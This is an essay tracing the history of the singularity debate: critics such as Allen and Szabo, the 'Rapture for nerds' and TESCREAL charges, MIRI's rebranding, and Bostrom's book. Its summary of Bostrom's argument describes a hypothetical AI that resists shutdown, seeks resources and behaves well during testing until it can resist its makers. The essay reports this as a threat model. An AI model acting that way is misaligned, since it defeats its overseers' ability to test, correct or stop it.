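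Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He argued that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before it was achieved. He accepted that such ignorance was not evidence that AI was near either, and that Moore's law was no use for predicting its arrival. His argument is good against "many centuries", but anyone who accepts it can say very little about when AI will arrive.

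Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, published his doubts in early 2011. He did not think self-improvement was absurd, since computers had helped to design better computers since the first compilers and circuit-design programs. But he expected all such growth to level off. Information processing needs matter, and a civilisation spreading no faster than light can reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. A reader answered that the limit was too distant to be relevant. The physicist Seth Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is about 113 doublings above Kurzweil's figure for one brain.

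Szabo's economic argument was more original. He argued that modern economies depend on extreme specialisation and that computing had developed the same way, taking over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting. He expected specialised programs to beat any general intelligence in the market, leaving little reason to build one. He also thought that machine learning could discover only what its simulations represented accurately, and that most simulations of the real world were poor. John Koza, for example, had worked for about 20 years on programs that evolve by a kind of natural selection, and had produced roughly 20 useful inventions, mostly electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. A commenter replied that Google wanted to answer any question a user might ask, and that people would pay for such a service however many specialised programs existed.

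### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's date of 2045 was far too early. They did not rule out a singularity, but thought it would be "a very long time coming". Allen was interested in the subject and had founded an institute for brain science.

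Their argument, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out step by step, starts from the need for software as well as hardware. Engineers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require scientific progress to speed up enormously, and Allen and Greaves thought it was more likely to slow down. They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because scientists find more variation the more closely they look. They thought the other two routes would not avoid the problem. Duplicating a brain would also require knowing how it works, and AI programs built from scratch were brittle, performing well at one task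 and failing outside it.

The complexity brake applies Novella's point about speech recognition to all of brain science, and Hanson had raised much the same doubt on the Extropians' list in 1996. It works against Kurzweil's law only if the difficulty grows at least as fast as the tools improve. Allen and Greaves gave good reasons to think that the difficulty was growing, but they did not measure how fast, and Myers had criticized Kurzweil for the same lack of measurement.

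Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, began by saying that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. He then answered the objection that his law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics are not physical laws in that sense either, since they describe the predictable overall result of countless unpredictable molecular collisions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has derived the pace of invention from the behaviour of inventors the way physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules.

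On software, Kurzweil cited a report by the US president's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving it. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This refutes the belief that software never improves, which Lanier had come close to holding. But the planning problem had an exact mathematical statement from the start, whereas no one knew how to state the problem Allen and Greaves were writing about.

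Other readers questioned whether anyone needed to understand the brain. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. That is true once they know which details to scan, but Rose and Koch disagreed with the enthusiasts about which details of the brain those were. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, made a stronger objection in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*. The commenter wrote that Allen concentrated too much on copying human intelligence. Allen's example was a program that could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, and the commenter suspected that once programs could make such inferences, AI with the full range of human abilities would not be far off.

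### A philosopher lays out the premises

David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of mind, spoke at the 2009 summit, where he asked whether an uploaded mind would still be "me". Zimmer described his heavy-metal haircut and felt obliged to add that he "was not, in fact, insane". In 2010 Chalmers published a long paper on the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He thought the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and that this was a shame because the argument for an intelligence explosion deserved the same scrutiny as any other.

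He began with three levels. AI is a machine as intelligent as a human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He added to each premise the condition that no disaster, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents it.

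In support of the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and that evolution has already produced intelligence without planning. For the second, he argued that people are likely to build the first AI by a method they can go on improving, so that better computers and algorithms would produce better AI. Ordinary human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it cannot be improved in this way. The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers pointed out that it assumes each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, its successor is only 5% more intelligent than that machine, and the gain keeps halving, the series levels off at a little over 20% above the first designer.

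The critics' objections apply to different parts of Chalmers's argument. Allen and Greaves doubted that the first premise would come true by 2045, but not that it would ever come true. Aaronson guessed that it would take many centuries or millennia, which might be beyond Chalmers's time limit. Szabo questioned whether "more intelligent" refers to a single quantity. If it doesn't, all three premises are in doubt, and Chalmers spent some time on ways to restate the argument without that assumption. The steep rise in difficulty that Novella described would count against the third premise if it applied to designing AI.

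Hanson, who had been debating the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky, noted in *When Is "Soon"?* that Chalmers was trying to make a much more general claim than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky imagined something like a machine in a basement that grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Chalmers's claim, which was about centuries, covers both that scenario and growth so slow that nobody alive at the start would see the end. The two would call for very different precautions.

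Chalmers wrote that software was the bottleneck, so extending hardware curves was a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. In 2012 the journal published 26 commentaries on the paper, along with his reply.

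## The charge that the singularity is a religion

Critics of the singularity have borrowed the word "Rapture" since at least 1996. Many evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, when Christ will take living believers up to heaven before the disasters of the last days. John Horgan made a similar complaint when he called the movement a cult. The charge requires no knowledge of computing or neuroscience, which helps explain why journalists took it up so readily. But some of the first people to make it were Extropians, who knew the singularity idea well and were tired of hearing about it.

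### A joke from inside the group

In December 1996 Anders Sandberg, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, complained about "singularity-worship". He wrote that many members thought the singularity was inevitable and easy, though this belief had no more real support than the belief that the dictatorship of the proletariat was inevitable. He asked to see a well-researched paper. Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship*, and was distressed that "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list when nobody could agree on what it was, when it would come or whether it would be good.

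Yudkowsky replied the same day. He granted that his enthusiasm looked like "religious ecstasy" but denied that his views came from the apocalyptic tradition. He based them on two observations: people cannot imagine a mind much cleverer than their own, and cleverer people make faster progress, including in making people cleverer. Anyone could dispute these claims on their merits. But he also wrote that every argument against the singularity came from "your merely human mind", which dismisses all objections in advance and makes him sound much like a religious believer.

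Another complaint on the list was that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". This baffled Yudkowsky until he met a case of it. *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997) describes a professor working on more efficient chickens who had read Yudkowsky's essay on the singularity and thought of retiring, because he believed everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by arguing that better chickens would feed more people and so help bring about the singularity. Yudkowsky then conceded that the idea could make people passive. Sandberg replied by distinguishing optimists who relax because they expect things to get better from optimists who set out to improve them.

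Outsiders were already using the word "cult". *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the *Observer*, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" of about 360 paid-up members, with its own handshake and greeting. The word became more serious in March 1997, when 39 members of Heaven's Gate, who expected a spacecraft to collect them, killed themselves near San Diego. A few days later, *Heaven's Gate / extropian link found* (Leitl, 1997) quoted a list member's report that a San Diego newspaper had connected Heaven's Gate to the Extropians. One of the dead had left a copy of an Extropian publication at his parents' home.

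The Extropians went on joking. In *Singularity debate*, Yudkowsky (1998) retold the history of the idea in the style of the King James Bible. He wrote that each man saw the singularity "as if he himself had invented it", which fairly describes how its theorists had behaved.

### From a novel to the newspapers

The phrase is usually credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, but he may not have invented it. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* attributes "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), which came out two years after Forste's message. In an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere. Within a year of the novel, Shalizi's *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999) was using the phrase as a synonym for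 the singularity.

People who quote the line as a refutation tend to forget that in the novel the nerds are right and their Rapture happens. Hanson (2000) observed in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* that "people like us are clearly the bad guys", but their wrongdoing in the novel is not a mistaken prediction about the future.

Journalists' tone changed over the next decade. In *On our way to the technorapture*, Williams (1999) reviewed the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* for the business magazine *Red Herring*, alongside a book about Americans awaiting the end of the world. He reported that "technorapture" was the Extropians' own joke, and he was impressed enough by Moravec's last two chapters to want to reread them.

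By 2008 the comparison to religion had gone from a joke to an explanation of why people believed in the singularity. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the special report in IEEE Spectrum, Glenn Zorpette linked the singularitarians' "creed" to the ancient human wish to transcend death. He wrote that this was why people called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". He thought it also explained why singularitarians predicted such early dates, since a computer that becomes conscious 400 years from now is no use to someone obsessed with his own mortality. He acknowledged that some versions of the singularity leave out eternal life, but said little more about them.

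Richard Dooling published a book called *Rapture for the Geeks* the same year, and in 2012 Stross and Cory Doctorow published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In an online discussion of the novel, a reader quoted a *New York Times* article that paired MacLeod's phrase with a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*. Kelly had noticed that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die.

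That part of the charge can be checked against dated predictions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no sign that forecasters placed it just within their own lifetimes. But more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to the date soon.

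### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, turned the joke into a detailed comparison in an article in 2008 and a book in 2010. He used the term "Apocalyptic AI" mainly for the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares these with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The last column of the table adds I. J. Good's hypothesis for contrast.

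| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Evil rules and good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die | The argument needs no complaint about it |
| The break | God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned | Evolution makes it inevitable, within decades | It follows if someone builds a machine that designs better machines |
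| New bodies | The saved receive angelic bodies | Minds move into machines, and simulations bring back the dead | None |
| The new world | A purified kingdom without end | Intelligence spreads until the universe "wakes up" | Unknown, and safe only if the machine is docile |

Geraci's middle column is well supported. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of dying, and Kurzweil wrote openly of a spiritual quest and the need for a new religion. Geraci also noted exceptions, such as the British engineer Kevin Warwick, who expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

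Geraci wrote that religious promises in popular science deserve public debate whether or not the predictions are accurate, because they affect what governments and companies fund. He did not offer the comparison with religion as a reason to disbelieve the forecasts, a point that critics who cite him against the singularity often leave out.

Geraci's claim about causes is more doubtful. He argued that hopes of uploading result from Jewish and Christian ideas that pervade Western culture, and he used Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, objects can have a sacred power, and when Japanese factories installed their first robots, priests sometimes performed rites and workers brought flowers. He thought this helped explain why the Japanese welcomed robots into public life without much talk of escaping the body. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion. The resemblance could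 also have a simpler source. Most people do not want to die, and anyone who thinks a machine might prevent death will come up with something like a new body without drawing on the Book of Revelation.

Also in 2008, Amarnath Amarasingam published a study of futurology as a new religious movement, the term scholars prefer to "cult". Geraci had compared books, but this category describes groups and their leaders. It fits parts of the singularity movement quite well, because Kurzweil had admirers who followed his advice on food supplements and paid to hear him at summits. But learned societies also have revered founders and annual meetings, so these features don't by themselves show that a movement is religious.

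In 2018 some of these scholars met for a conference in Bedford, England, on a lawn that had belonged to the Panacea Society, whose members believed it was the site of the Garden of Eden. The society's last member died in 2012, after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return. The journal *Zygon* published four papers from the conference in 2019.

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) wrote that scientists who promise immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work" and so compete with churches. Beth Singler traced both the hopes and the fears about AI to anxiety. Victoria Lorrimar asked how much thinking depends on having a body, which bears on whether uploading could work at all. Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci for overlooking the history of race and colonialism.

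### TESCREAL

Race is central to the best-known recent version of the charge, made by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. In 2023 they coined the acronym "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Cosmists hope to spread new kinds of minds through space. The Rationalists are the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

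Gebru and Torres argue that these seven groups share members and ideas, and that they all descend from eugenics, which in its first wave tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. The bundle exemplifies a second wave, according to the summary of their paper in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). Believers in the bundle helped make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's, the goal of the leading laboratories. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the old racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Torres has also called the bundle a secular religion that promises a heaven of our own making.

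There is evidence that transhumanism descends partly from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In January 2023 the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* gives the movement more flattering ancestors, including Benjamin Franklin and the French materialist La Mettrie, who thought people were collections of springs, but these are compatible with a link to eugenics.

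But an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which people still use. Origins are a reason to look for inherited mistakes. One candidate is the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, which eugenicists needed to rank people. Nick Szabo questioned the same assumption when he argued that specialised programs would beat general ones. The assumption matters a good deal to the singularity, and critics can test it regardless of where it came from.

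Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on eugenics. They write in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, that engineers cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. An engineer can test whether a bridge carries the load in its specification, but a machine that is supposed to do anything has no such specification. Developers can test for particular dangers, though they may overlook an important one.

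The fullest reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which accepts that the label helps outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as a creed that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. On the charge of secular religion, Brennan sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for purpose in improving this world, which they have done since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

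Brennan thinks the quarrel is mainly about facts, because someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. This is mostly right, although philosophy still affects how much people should give up to reduce a small risk. Others replied less patiently. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* mostly made fun of Gebru, and Truthdig reported that Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, adopting the label as a joke, as the Extropians had done with "technorapture".

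*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how some researchers in AI ethics used the religion label to deny that work on aligning advanced AI was morally or intellectually legitimate. This boundary-work often accompanied the charge that alignment work distracts from present harms.

Critics still make the comparison with religion, but their targets have become much more powerful. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a belief that technology is better than every other way of solving problems, which sometimes takes the form of "quasi-religious faith". *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) adopts Gebru and Torres's point that the bundle of ideologies, like Christianity, depends on both utopia and apocalypse. It adds that fear of the apocalypse drives believers to try to build superintelligence first, and that the humanity they hope to save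 leaves out Black and marginalised people. A 2026 guide by Globaia is more careful, noting that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

In 1996, critics used the comparison to religion to dismiss the Extropians. Critics now use it to explain why some very rich companies behave as they do, where it competes with ordinary explanations. Vinge argued in 1993 that the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that if one group held back, another would go ahead. A company that believes this about its rivals will race them whether or not its managers have faith in the singularity.

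### Proponents answer the charge

In November 2009 Michael Anissimov, who handled media for the Singularity Institute, turned the charge against his opponents. On his blog he attacked Futurisms, a blog run by the journal *The New Atlantis*, using an article that claimed all prominent critics of transhumanism were religious. He wrote that they wanted immortality as much as he did but "think they can get it through magic".

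The New Atlantis replied that calling an argument religious does not refute it, and neither does exposing the beliefs behind it. The bloggers said that they and critics such as Francis Fukuyama relied on reasons that anyone could assess. This is a good defence, and it would serve the singularitarians equally well. Yet in the same post the bloggers said that transhumanist promises rested largely on "faith and fantasy instead of reason and fact".

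The argument in the comment thread then improved. Anissimov admitted that his post had refuted nothing, though he still thought religion shapes how people judge such questions. Yudkowsky challenged the bloggers to name one paper on their side that dealt with advanced transhumanist writers, among whom he counted Bostrom, Hanson, More and himself. They named several pieces by their colleague Charles Rubin, and a commenter conceded that one of them was "reasonably engaged". In another post, The New Atlantis reported that an essay by Rubin had led Anissimov to see a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking. By October 2010, according to Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*, Anissimov was urging exercise on transhumanists who expected technology to save them.

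The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a broader complaint in his 2017 *Slate Star Codex* post "In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future", a reply to an essay in *Boston Review* by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. She had sorted futurists into four groups by whether they were optimists and whether they expected a singularity. Alexander objected that she described their wealth, race, sex and supposed sexual frustrations but never gave a reason why a singularity would or would not happen. He compared her with Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who in 1733 published a novel made up of letters from the late twentieth century. In the novel, technology had not changed, and the letters were mainly about how bad Catholics still were.

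Alexander was right that futurists' incomes cannot show what machines will do. But it is still reasonable to ask who the futurists are, because the people who imagine the future also influence which problems get funded. Alexander's ending did not help his case, and Geraci could have used it as an example of religious language. Alexander wrote that after a good singularity he would promise readers infinite wealth and immortality, if the words still meant anything by then, and that we might "turn into gods".

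### When a resemblance counts as evidence

Stross stated the inference openly in *Dude, You Broke the Future* (2018), the text of a talk he gave in late December 2017: "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion." He then argued separately that there was little evidence of human-like, self-directed AI arriving soon, and some evidence that hardly anyone wanted it. Both parts have aged badly, since AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own and some of the world's largest companies are trying to build more capable ones. The resemblance to religion is about as strong as it was when he gave the talk, so it cannot have been much of a guide to what machines would do.

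The pattern is also too common to distinguish true forecasts from false ones. Warnings about climate change follow this pattern, with a corrupt present, an approaching break and a better world for those who change their ways, but they rest on good measurements. Sandberg found the same pattern in Marxism, which forecast a revolution that did not happen where Marx expected it.

The resemblance can reveal a motive, and a motive affects how much weight an expert's word deserves. Suppose you give a forecast a 20% chance before asking anyone. If a disinterested expert who would endorse 90% of true forecasts and 20% of false ones endorses it, your estimate should rise to 53%. If the expert longs for the forecast to be true, and would endorse 90% of true forecasts but 80% of false ones, your estimate should rise only to 22%. The longing makes the endorsement almost worthless, but you would need evidence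 about the forecast itself to go below 20%.

Motives distort predictions most when the predicted date can pass without consequences. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, and when he did not, some decided that the date was right but the event had happened in heaven. Yudkowsky told the Extropians in 1996 that he hated discussing anything later than 2010, because transhumans would be around to solve it. That date passed too, though by then he had disowned much of his early writing. Vinge protected himself better by giving a range of years and describing in advance what the world would look like if he was wrong.

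The religious parallel fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely, especially where they promise uploading, the return of the dead and a universe that wakes up. It fits Yudkowsky's 1996 writing in tone. Vinge describes a sudden break and an unknowable world beyond it, but he promises nobody salvation. Forecasts that AI will kill everyone involve an apocalypse but no heaven, so a wish to live forever cannot explain them, although a wish to feel important might.

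The charge of religion fits Good's hypothesis worst. Whether each generation of machines can design the next one faster is a research question, and other people can find and correct errors in estimates made from data. Good did open his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, which makes the machine sound like a saviour, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

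## New names and respected sponsors, 2010–2021

By 2010 some of the singularity movement's sympathisers agreed with outsiders that it looked like a cult, and said so on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum. They worried that his manner was keeping able people away from a subject they thought important. By 2015 the subject had a widely read book by an Oxford professor, the support of Stephen Hawking and $10 million from Elon Musk, and most of the people promoting it had stopped using the word "singularity".

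### The 2010 quarrel over public relations

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics, posting as multifoliaterose, advised LessWrong's readers to stop giving money to the Singularity Institute until its staff spoke more carefully. He wanted more people to think about existential risk, but most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe Yudkowsky's claims. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) argues that this disbelief was leading them to doubt the cause as well.

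Multifoliaterose wrote that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and the speaker's cause, especially if the claim looks like a bid for status. Others then avoid the subject so that they won't be associated with it. His main example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague would have to recognise another Yudkowsky if one turned up, since he knew of nobody else who could take over the project. Readers could not check this, even if it was true. Multifoliaterose concluded that such remarks increased existential risk and that donating to the institute probably did more harm than good. He acknowledged that Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, thought its overall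 influence was positive.

One newcomer to the site called the post an understatement. The newcomer accepted that the risks deserved more attention but kept seeing signs of crackpots, the worst being the treatment of a member called Roko. A month earlier, Roko had posted a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and Roko left. Another member checked LessWrong against two published lists for recognising cults and decided that it met both, while someone else used the same lists and decided that it probably wasn't a cult.

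Yudkowsky replied that he would rather have a few very good allies than many who thought "oh, cool" and did nothing. Vladimir Nesov, another member, objected that pretending to be less confident than you are is equivalent to lying. Another commenter blamed the institute's isolation. People who study epidemics have to satisfy referees and funding bodies, the commenter wrote, which improves their public relations, so an organisation worried about AI should at least be in close touch with AI researchers.

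Another commenter asked how a politician or billionaire with no technical training was supposed to choose between Yudkowsky and hundreds of experts who saw no danger. The advice was to learn enough to judge, but few of them were going to do that. They were more likely to listen to someone they already had reason to trust, and in 2010 the institute had hardly anyone like that to offer.

On October 1 multifoliaterose published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes he had made. He had started posting while the institute's staff were busy running their annual summit, carried on while he was upset, and shown no one at the institute a draft. He had since learned from long conversations with Shulman that he had misread some of the institute's policies and had not known about some of its useful work. He did not accept Nesov's objection, arguing that a writer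 who gives the reasons before the conclusion sounds less arrogant without hiding anything.

In February 2014 he added a note to the original post. He wrote that he had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, and that his concerns, though legitimate, had mattered less than he thought. He also wrote that the institute had changed so much that his concerns no longer applied.

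### The institute gives up its name

Some of the changes followed advice that members had been giving for years. *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a LessWrong post from about 2011, lists what a hostile and eloquent outsider could say after a quick look at the group: that it believed in a good or bad singularity as its heaven or hell, frightened people and then asked them for money, and placed itself above mainstream experts. One reply pointed out that anyone who looked up the institute's accomplishments would find no peer-reviewed journal articles. The commenter thought that skipping the journals had helped put the institute almost a decade ahead of academic work on machine ethics, but that without papers in ordinary academic language, its staff would have to keep answering the same beginners' questions.

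Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with making the institute more professional and improving its relations with donors and AI researchers. He also oversaw the sale of the annual summit to Singularity University, Kurzweil's school, which had first approached the institute in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase in December 2012, and the deal also included the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that he wanted to hire mathematicians.

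In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had spent 12 years mainly building a movement and would now spend much more of its money on research. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that reliably benefits people.

The institute needed a new name because it had sold the old one, but embarrassment also affected its choice. MIRI (2013) reported that, in its market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It therefore chose a bland, academic-sounding name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader passed on a friend's opinion that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler, but was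 glad to be rid of a word that had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions.

"Friendly AI" lasted only a little longer. *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, a post about what to call MIRI's research, says the phrase sounds whimsical and might suggest that the institute is trying to build C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. "Safety" was easier to understand, and governments like to say they fund it. "Alignment" came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015, according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, and it spread widely from 2018.

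The new terms, unlike "singularitarian", could also describe people who did not expect a singularity. Someone working on AI safety only had to think that a machine might do something its makers did not intend, which most engineers already believe. This made the field much easier to join, but it also made it harder to tell from a person's job whether they believed in an intelligence explosion.

Universities also supported work on the subject in these years. Nick Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The technology site CNET made fun of the topic but not the founders in its headline, "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk".

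### Bostrom's book

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, dropped the word "singularity" within four pages, writing that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations" and that his argument did not need it. He did not rely on growth curves either, though he described Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial age. The first change made doubling about 246 times as fast and the second about 144 times. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days, which Bostrom gave as about two weeks.

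The central argument starts from Good's intelligence explosion and concerns what the resulting machine would do. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not care about people. Whatever its goal, more resources will usually help it and being switched off will usually hinder it, so it has a reason to acquire resources and prevent a shutdown. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a machine that expects its makers to correct it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist them. If it also improves faster than anyone can respond, people might have no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. Bostrom thought the possibility deserved the utmost seriousness even if its probability was only moderately small.

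He was as sceptical about dates as any critic. He noted that the expected arrival of human-level AI had been receding by about a year every year. He called twenty years a "sweet spot" for forecasters because it was soon enough to attract attention and about as long as many of them had left in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of AI predictions had seemed to support this, but the institute later added a note to its summary of the study that an error in the dataset had affected the findings.

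Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once worked with the Singularity Institute, wrote in a long review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky had stated nearly all the book's main ideas before or at the same time (Goertzel, 2015). He thought Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to feel that they belonged to an exclusive club, while Bostrom addressed the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". He compared the book with Chalmers's paper on the singularity, which had also made other people's arguments more rigorous. His main complaint was that both men had arguments that a catastrophe was possible and would be terrible, but in informal discussion these tended to turn into arguments that it was likely.

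Neil Lawrence, a British professor of machine learning, discussed Bostrom's book in his blog post *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016). He admired Bostrom's attempt to think thirty or more years ahead, but complained that the book did not define intelligence. He also feared that ideas that were implausible or misrepresented current research would become memes in an important debate.

Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* was less patient, arguing that for every scenario in which Bostrom's advice saves us there is another in which it kills us. The reviewer compared the advice to trying to prevent a storm a thousand years from now by stopping a butterfly from flapping its wings. This would be a good objection if nobody could say anything about how a machine's behaviour depends on its design, but then no precaution would make sense. That assumption is the extreme form of Vinge's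 claim, which Yudkowsky had criticised in 2007.

Bostrom had been a transhumanist since the 1990s, and this did surprisingly little harm to his reputation. The New Yorker's November 2015 profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, calls the transhumanists "a fractious quasi-utopian movement" waiting for the Singularity, but it describes Bostrom as a philosopher of remarkable influence.

### Hawking and Musk

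On May 1, 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out, the Independent published an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, though the headline named only Hawking. His co-authors were Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They opened with the new film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who uploads his mind, and warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that Good's intelligence explosion was possible. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, we would not simply promise to leave the lights on. Yet they said little serious research on these issues was going on outside four nonprofit institutes, which they listed.

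One of the four organisations was MIRI. Another was the Cambridge centre, where Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board. The University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned this, but the newspaper article did not. This was not improper, but the four authors were not quite as detached from the cause as they seemed. They also made the same argument that Vinge had made in 1993, and used the same word, "singularity".

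Hawking repeated the warning that December in a BBC interview that also covered his new speech software, which predicted his next word from the words he had used before. He said that full AI would "take off on its own" and could "spell the end of the human race" (World Economic Forum, 2014).

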